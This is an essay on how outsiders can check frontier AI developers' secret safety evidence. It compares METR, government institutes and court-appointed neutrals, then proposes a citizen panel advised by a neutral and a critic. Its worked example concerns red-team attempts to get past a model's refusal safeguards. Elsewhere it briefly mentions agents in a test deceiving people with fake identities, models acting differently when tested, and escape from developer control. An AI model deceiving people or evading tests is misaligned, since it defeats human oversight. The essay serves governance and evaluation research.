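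Redaction was much lighter when METR had less access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on non-public material, such as a draft internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, but contained no specific redactions requested by Anthropic. The later assessment covered subjects of great interest to competitors, such as computing power and the rate of progress. Deeper access may therefore improve an evaluator's conclusions but allow the public to see a smaller share of the reasons for them.

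Evaluators also have to persuade developers that they can keep secrets. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and others later probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but a developer could fairly cite such incidents as a reason to limit what evaluators take with them.

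Evaluators also have secrets, including their test questions. A developer that knows the questions in advance could train its model to answer them, so the model would pass without being any safer. Working on the developer's premises and equipment protects the developer's secrets but may make the evaluator's tests harder to hide. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both sides, possibly with cryptography or special hardware.

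### Government evaluators and the Illinois audits

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also test frontier models. OpenAI reported working with both, as well as with METR and Apollo, in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. It also said it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model.

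Developers do not choose or pay these government evaluators, a clear advantage over the private arrangements. But both governments set up their institutes without legal power to demand models, so access depended on the companies' cooperation. An institute that wants to see the next model therefore has some reason to avoid offending its developer.

The British institute published a report on a failure of its own, in which AI agents in one of its security tests created fake human identities and used them to deceive people. This openness is encouraging, but it is not strong evidence of how the institute would handle a damaging discovery that a developer wanted to keep quiet.

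Illinois has gone further by making outside examination compulsory. A law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits will more closely resemble the work of a court-appointed neutral if someone other than the developer picks the auditor. Companies normally hire their own financial auditors, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

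### How the evaluators compare with a court's neutral

A judge can appoint an expert whom neither party wants, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines their secrets. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

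METR's published criticism of Anthropic counts against the strongest version of this argument. But METR agreed both times that the risk was low, so its criticism did Anthropic little harm. A harder test would be a finding that the company should hold back a valuable model. Gyges is right about authority, and Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails on the same point, because Anthropic can end METR's access but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

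None of the private evaluators can compel a company to hand over anything. Transluce may ask for more access during its six weeks at OpenAI, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then hold a refusal against the company, as the special master in New Jersey did when the breath tester's manufacturer would not hand over its code. Publishing refusals helps only with material the evaluator knows to ask for, so broad access like METR's at Anthropic is considerably better than a list of approved files. Evaluators do not need permission if a developer publishes the model itself, and METR has tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement. But they cannot see unreleased models or internal records this way.

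A court-appointed expert must report any findings to both parties. The evaluators mostly have permission to publish rather than a duty to, though a nonprofit that depends on its reputation has good reason to publish. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is somewhat like a judge who reads a sealed report, except that it belongs to the organization under examination.

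The largest difference is that nobody with access to the same evidence can cross-examine the evaluators. The closest thing to a cross-examination came in late November, when Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on its research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

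Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the committee would keep the report confidential, so a reason not to publish it did not justify withholding it from the committee. He asked for a copy by December 11. He has the better argument, though members of Parliament may be no more able than most judges to interpret the missing data. The committee could ask a specialist from outside METR to read the report in confidence and advise whether the evidence supports the conclusions. A citizen panel would need a specialist too. Anthropic would have to trust one more person with the secret, but that is less risky than giving the full report to every member of the committee.

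## Placing a neutral between frontier developers and a citizen panel

A citizen panel that had to judge an unreleased AI model would have the same problem as Byrne's committee and less power to demand documents. No published proposal appears to give such a panel its own neutral to read the developer's secret evidence and explain it to the members. Any design for one is therefore an inference from experience in courts and, to a lesser extent, inside AI companies.

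### The closest proposals

In 2023 the leading voices in the debate over AI rules were mostly asking for a new government agency. An article in Fortune (2023) called instead for randomly chosen citizens to govern AI, and complained that Sam Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus had testified to Congress without mentioning the public. Many proposals still leave the public out. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could eventually authorize the release of risky models based on independent tests.

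*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) comes closest to proposing a citizen panel with a neutral. A council of 100 Americans chosen by lot would get a three-month briefing, then serve for two years. It would select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow, and companies would have to adopt one of them to win certain federal contracts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyze the candidate constitutions for the council and evaluate how models trained under each one perform.

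The center would do much of a neutral's work, but the members could read the constitutions themselves and disagree with its analysis, which they could not do with secret test results. The center would also help prepare the briefing, so the same body would teach the members about AI and then advise them on their decision.

Two other proposals keep citizens away from secret technical evidence. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* describes a global assembly in which citizens set limits on AI and an expert body turns them into standards. The assembly would not approve individual classified operations. Xiyue's *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) proposes that assemblies decide how much risk is acceptable and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. They would not diagnose technical incidents, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge,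 and sharing the details could be dangerous.

This division is sensible, but the review of institutions could still depend on secrets. Citizens cannot decide whether a company acted responsibly after a monitoring failure unless someone tells them when its managers learned of it.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body that would read companies' answers about who controls their AI and publish a judgment on whether the answers hold up. It would not inspect models or certify their safety, so it would need access to little secret information. A neutral could well adopt its rule that no funder may see a judgment before publication unless the funder is the organization being judged.

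### What a court has and a panel lacks

A neutral's report is more useful to a judge than it would be to a group of volunteers, because the judge can act on it and make the parties cooperate.

| What a court has | An example | What a panel could have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel evidence | A judge ordered tests for an earthquake fault after the defendants had denied access | A law that blocks release until the neutral has seen the evidence |
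| Opposing parties | Draeger's expert found the breath tester's error while a rival firm was reading the code | A paid critic with the same access as the neutral |
| Sanctions | A special master can penalize a party that refuses to hand over evidence | Fines, and penalties for an executive who swears to a false account |
| Reasoned rulings | Pratt's opinion shows where he followed Davis and where he went further | Written reasons from the panel, separate from the neutral's report |
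| Appeal | The Sixth Circuit refused to treat an expert with ties to the defense as neutral | Court review of the procedure and of conflicts of interest |

A court has to rule for one side, so missing evidence can help the party that hid it. A panel that decides on release has an advantage here because it can leave the model unreleased until it gets an answer, and the delay costs the developer money. But the developer could keep using the model internally, where it can also do harm, so the law would have to cover internal use too.

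### How experts influence citizen panels

Citizens' assemblies already rely heavily on experts. Newig, of Leuphana University, reviewed 92 studies of assemblies and similar panels and found substantial evidence that expert input influences both the discussions and the recommendations. Newig does not treat this influence as a problem in itself. Organizers invite experts to inform participants, who often change their minds as they learn.

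Much of the change in panelists' views may happen before they start debating. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury of twelve Australians who considered the future of a road through a rainforest. The jurors' views changed more while they were receiving information than during the formal discussion afterwards. Twelve people are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that whoever controls the information considerably influences the outcome.

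Three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland, held in 2013 and 2014 with 47 participants in total, heard witnesses give evidence and argue for competing positions on one Saturday, then deliberated on a second Saturday two or three weeks later. In between, a skeptical juror could look up a witness's claims or visit a wind farm. Members of a panel that depended on secret test results could not check the evidence in any comparable way.

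Before-and-after surveys can show that an assembly's members changed their minds, but not which speaker was responsible. *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?* (Fabre, Apouey and colleagues, 2021) put identical questions to members of France's 150-person climate convention and to the general public. It found the members broadly representative and tracked how their opinions developed. To measure one expert's influence, researchers would have to vary the expert between otherwise identical panels, as the mock-juror experiments did.

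Choosing speakers also means deciding what counts as expertise, an issue Lightbody and Roberts (2019) raise in *Experts*. If the organizer of an AI panel invites only engineers, the panel may learn how often a safeguard fails but not how a failure affects a hospital. Organizers can influence the result even more by writing the options that members vote on. In Britain's 2020 climate assembly, members mostly voted on options that experts had prepared, while members of the French convention drafted their own measures with experts' help.

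The organizers of a citizen panel are not always independent of its subject. The EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, ran a four-day citizens' assembly on AI in 2025. The center considers informing the public about AI part of its mission, and it knows the subject well. But it also does research on AI, so it has an interest in how the public regards the field. Nothing suggests that it misused its position, though the participants would have had trouble noticing if it had.

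One remedy is to let the members decide which experts to invite and what information to get, as participants in the Dutch climate assembly of 2025 did as far as possible. *Citizen's Climate Convention*, from the French think tank Terra Nova, recommends that the law guarantee independent organizers, access to a range of information, and transparency, so that citizens could enforce these principles against whoever commissions or runs an assembly.

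As a more technical safeguard, *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) suggests that when software selects arguments for citizens to read, the citizens should be able to work out for themselves why they saw those arguments and not others. The paper found that software meeting this requirement covered the arguments almost as completely as software without it. A neutral could likewise publish the rule for selecting secret files, even when the files stay secret.

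### A release decision, step by step

Suppose a law bars the release of certain powerful models unless a panel of 100 people chosen by lot approves them. A company wants to release a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. The model has safeguards meant to make it refuse to help with attacks. Security specialists have made 400 attempts to get around them, and the panel's decision will probably depend on the results. The company keeps the details of the attempts secret because publishing a successful one would show others how to repeat it.

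The panel first needs a neutral, but it should not have to judge the candidates' technical merit, since even an experienced judge in the New Jersey breath tester case felt poorly equipped to choose a software reviewer. A public official could instead publish a list of qualified people with their past employers, clients and research funding. The company and a critic of the release could each strike some names, and a lottery could choose from the rest. The neutral would also need permission for any outside work during the appointment, to avoid a dispute like the one that followed when the court-appointed expert in Oracle v. Google worked for Samsung. A levy on all developers could pay both the neutral and the critic, since Colleen Cunningham's case shows what can happen when nobody will fund a challenge.

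Next, the panel fixes the questions before anyone tells it the results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk more consistently, so that outsiders could compare them. A panel can settle this for its own case by choosing a limit in public. Here it decides that the safeguards should fail in no more than 5% of skilled attempts. It then gives the neutral written questions:

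- How often did the safeguards fail?
- Did the testers have enough skill, time and access to make a serious attempt?
- Is the model that they tested the one the company will release?
- What dangers could these tests not have revealed?

The panel does not ask the neutral whether the company should release the model, because the answer would decide the whole dispute. The D.C. Circuit canceled Lessig's appointment in the Microsoft case because the judge had handed him the entire case, and Davis's numerical ratings in the Altai case were close to a verdict. The company and the critic can comment on the wording of the panel's questions without revealing any secrets.

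The neutral then collects the evidence. A company executive swears that the index of safeguard tests is complete and includes abandoned tests, and the neutral can interview staff without a manager present. These interviews are worth insisting on because the breath tester's programmer revealed something that two code reviews had missed. If the company refuses access, the neutral reports the refusal and the panel treats the question as unanswered.

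Besides the 400 formal attempts, the company has logs of 20,000 earlier test conversations that its software marked as harmless. The neutral reads all 400 attempts and a random sample of 300 logs. If the software mislabeled 1% of the logs, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the sample has only a 1.5% chance of including any particular log, so the neutral also looks for unusual logs, much as Bass chose revealing documents from the Pentagon's files.

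The neutral finds that the safeguards failed in 12 of the 400 attempts, or 3%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 5%. The public report gives these figures and explains who the testers were, how long they worked and how the neutral selected the logs, but it leaves out the wording of the attempts. This is close to the minimum that Judge Tashima wanted from technical advisers, which was a summary of their advice without a transcript. The report should also use ordinary language, because mock jurors relied more on an expert's credentials when the testimony was complicated.

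The report also has to answer the fourth question honestly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. A 3% failure rate in attempts by people is weak evidence of what would happen with a team of AI agents that could make a million attempts.

A cleared critic now responds. This specialist may read the same secrets and has instructions to argue against release. The critic notices that the company counted as refusals 14 answers that described all but one step of an attack. If those count as failures, the safeguards failed 26 times, or 6.5%, which is above the panel's limit. The company replies that the missing step is the difficult one. The Düsseldorf patent courts similarly let the patent owner's lawyers read an inspection report that the owner's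 employees may not see.

The panel should receive both figures and the reason for the difference. Whether an almost complete answer counts as a failure depends partly on how hard the missing step is, which specialists can estimate, and partly on how cautious the public wants to be. A neutral who reported only "3%" would have made that choice for the panel. The neutral also lists what the company withheld and states whether the conclusions depend on it, as METR did at Anthropic. A court or regulator keeps a sealed copy of everything so that the company does not hold the only one.

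Finally, the panel asks questions, such as how long an ordinary criminal would need to work out the missing step. The neutral answers in front of the critic and the company, and a clerk records the exchange. If an answer would reveal a secret, the official who compiled the list decides whether the neutral may give it. If the official says no, the panel learns that the question went unanswered. The neutral leaves before the members deliberate. The Seventh Circuit removed a judge who had met his experts privately, and a panel that talked alone with its neutral would invite the same suspicion.

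The panel could approve the release, refuse it, or limit it to selected organizations, and would publish its reasons. A court could then check whether everyone had followed the procedure, without reconsidering how much risk the public should accept.

### Objections to the design

The neutral could gradually come to see things the developer's way. Worries about special interests capturing citizens' assemblies have been mostly theoretical so far, because governments have rarely given assemblies enough power to be worth capturing. A panel that could delay a valuable product and the neutral who serves it would both be much better targets. A non-renewable appointment removes one incentive to please the developer, but the neutral may still want a job there afterwards. Banning such jobs for a few years would help, but it would also discourage some good candidates.

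Members may also trust the neutral too much. In the experiment about an auditor who missed a fraud, mock jurors largely stopped considering an important fact once an independent panel had found negligence. The critic is the main protection against this, but the organizers could also test the members with a practice case in which the expert had only watched a demonstration by the company. If the members trusted that expert as much as one who had chosen the tests, either the members would need more training or the design did not work.

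The panel might also ratify whatever the neutral finds. Judges who appointed experts nearly always reported outcomes consistent with the expert's advice, and citizens would probably follow the neutral's advice too. But if the citizens chose the 5% limit themselves, they can accept the neutral's measurement without giving up their independence, because they have already made the decision that belongs to them. The objection is more serious when the evidence doesn't fit a limit that anyone could have set in advance. For example, if the neutral discovers that the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the panel would have to rely on the neutral's view of how worrying that is.

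The risk of leaks is a reason to give access to a neutral rather than directly to the panel. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, three people will leak it about 3% of the time, and 100 people about 63% of the time. The real chances are unknown. A hacker may also find one neutral's laptop easier to attack than the developer's systems, and METR's security incidents show that this concern is realistic. The neutral should therefore work on the developer's premises where possible, but prepare the tests elsewhere so that the developer cannot see them beforehand.

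The objection that this process would be too slow is harder to dismiss, because Bass took almost two years to report on 2,000 documents, and a model may be obsolete long before that. But the expert at the Cologne trade fair delivered a description within two weeks, and METR's most extensive assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. A standing panel whose members were already briefed and whose limits were already set could probably decide within three months if the neutral started work before the company finished training the model. That would still be too slow for an emergency, so a regulator would need the power to act before the panel decided.

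The most difficult problem may be finding qualified people without industry ties. Those who understand frontier models best have often worked for a developer or hope to. But not every task requires such a person. A statistician can check how the company counted failures, and a security auditor can judge whether the testers were competent. A small team could include both specialists and one former insider whose ties everyone knows about.

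An AI model could do some of the reading, but it should not be the neutral. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes using AI to consult the public on a global scale, but warns that models are not neutral instruments. She cites a comparison of 25 frontier models with surveys from 88 countries, which found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. A model owned by the company under examination, or by a competitor, would be an even worse choice.

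### Two opposed experts

Instead of using a neutral, a panel could hear one cleared expert for the company and one against it. This would save the neutral's fee, and each expert would have a strong reason to find the other's mistakes. Both could read the same evidence, which avoids the largest weakness of advocates in the economic models.

A panel that heard two opposed experts would still have to decide which one was right. In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, two opposed experts gave students little help with hard problems. Fines for lying work only if somebody can detect the lies. In the release case, the two experts might disagree about whether 12 or 26 attempts succeeded, and the panel members could not look at the answers. A neutral who had read the answers could at least confirm that the experts disagreed about the same 14. If a panel could afford only two people, a neutral and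 a critic would be a better choice than two advocates, because the company will explain its own case anyway.

### Cryptographic proofs

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger et al., 2022) considers disputes in which someone must either reveal a secret or leave a claim about it unproved. It suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to convince another person that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

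A standard illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a friend who cannot tell the two colors apart. The friend holds the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who sees the colors is always right, while someone who is guessing has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ but still does not know which is red.

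For secret software, the company first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fits only one version of the program. It can then prove a statement of this form:

*There is a program that matches this fingerprint, and it produces output y when given input x.*

Anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof about a program without seeing the program. A panel could use one to confirm that the company will release the same model that the specialists tested, though the neutral could do this more simply by comparing the models' digital fingerprints. A zero-knowledge proof could also show that the model got a certain score on a published test, without the panel having to trust the neutral or the company.

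But the proof covers only a statement that someone can write down exactly. It could establish that a scoring program counted 12 failures in 400 attempts, but not whether the 14 incomplete answers should count too or whether the testers were skilled. In the breath tester case, a valid proof that the machine had run the approved program would not have revealed the error in that program. Proofs about very large models also take far more computing power than running the models does. They are better suited to checking a few important facts in the neutral's report than to replacing the neutral.

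### Letting a judge decide

The last alternative is to leave the decision to a court, as in a bill that Anthropic circulated to congressional offices and Politico published in October 2026. The draft does not mention Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirmed that the bill translated its policy ideas into legislative language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement. Anthropic had asked in an earlier framework for governments to have the power to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

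Under the draft, the Commerce Department would need a court order to block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

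Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, adds that one federal court in Washington would hear these cases and could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. Outside evaluators would assess the largest developers' models every 180 days. The developer could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

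In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. But Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before Congress, would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price.

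Cimino defended the court's role, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, though he agreed that the standard of proof should not be so high that nobody uses the power. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the passage that would override state laws. Mowshowitz thinks the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue in court later, because some AI disasters could be irreversible. Both concerns are reasonable, and a short suspension that the court reviews within days would address much of each.

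A judge has the power to compel evidence, two opposing parties, sanctions, written reasons and an appeal, all of which a panel lacks. But the judge would understand the secret test results no better than most panel members. A judge who cannot evaluate the evidence will have to rely on somebody, even when deciding "without deference". The judge could appoint an expert under Rule 706, although 45 days is shorter than METR's longest assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that the evaluator the developer chooses would probably be the government's only source inside the company.

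The burden of proof is the biggest difference between the bill and the panel. In the release case, the company would need the panel's approval, and to get it the company would have to let the neutral see the evidence. Under the bill, the government would have to prove an imminent danger from records that the company holds. Showing that safeguards fail in 3% or even 6.5% of attempts might not prove such a danger, and the company could then release the model although most citizens would have refused. Shin's model of arbitration supports putting the burden on the party more likely to know the facts, which here is the developer.

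A judge's experience would be more useful in supporting a panel. The judge could order the company to give the neutral access, decide which details must stay secret, and remove a neutral with a conflict of interest. Courts already do all of these things, and none requires the judge to decide how much danger the public should accept.
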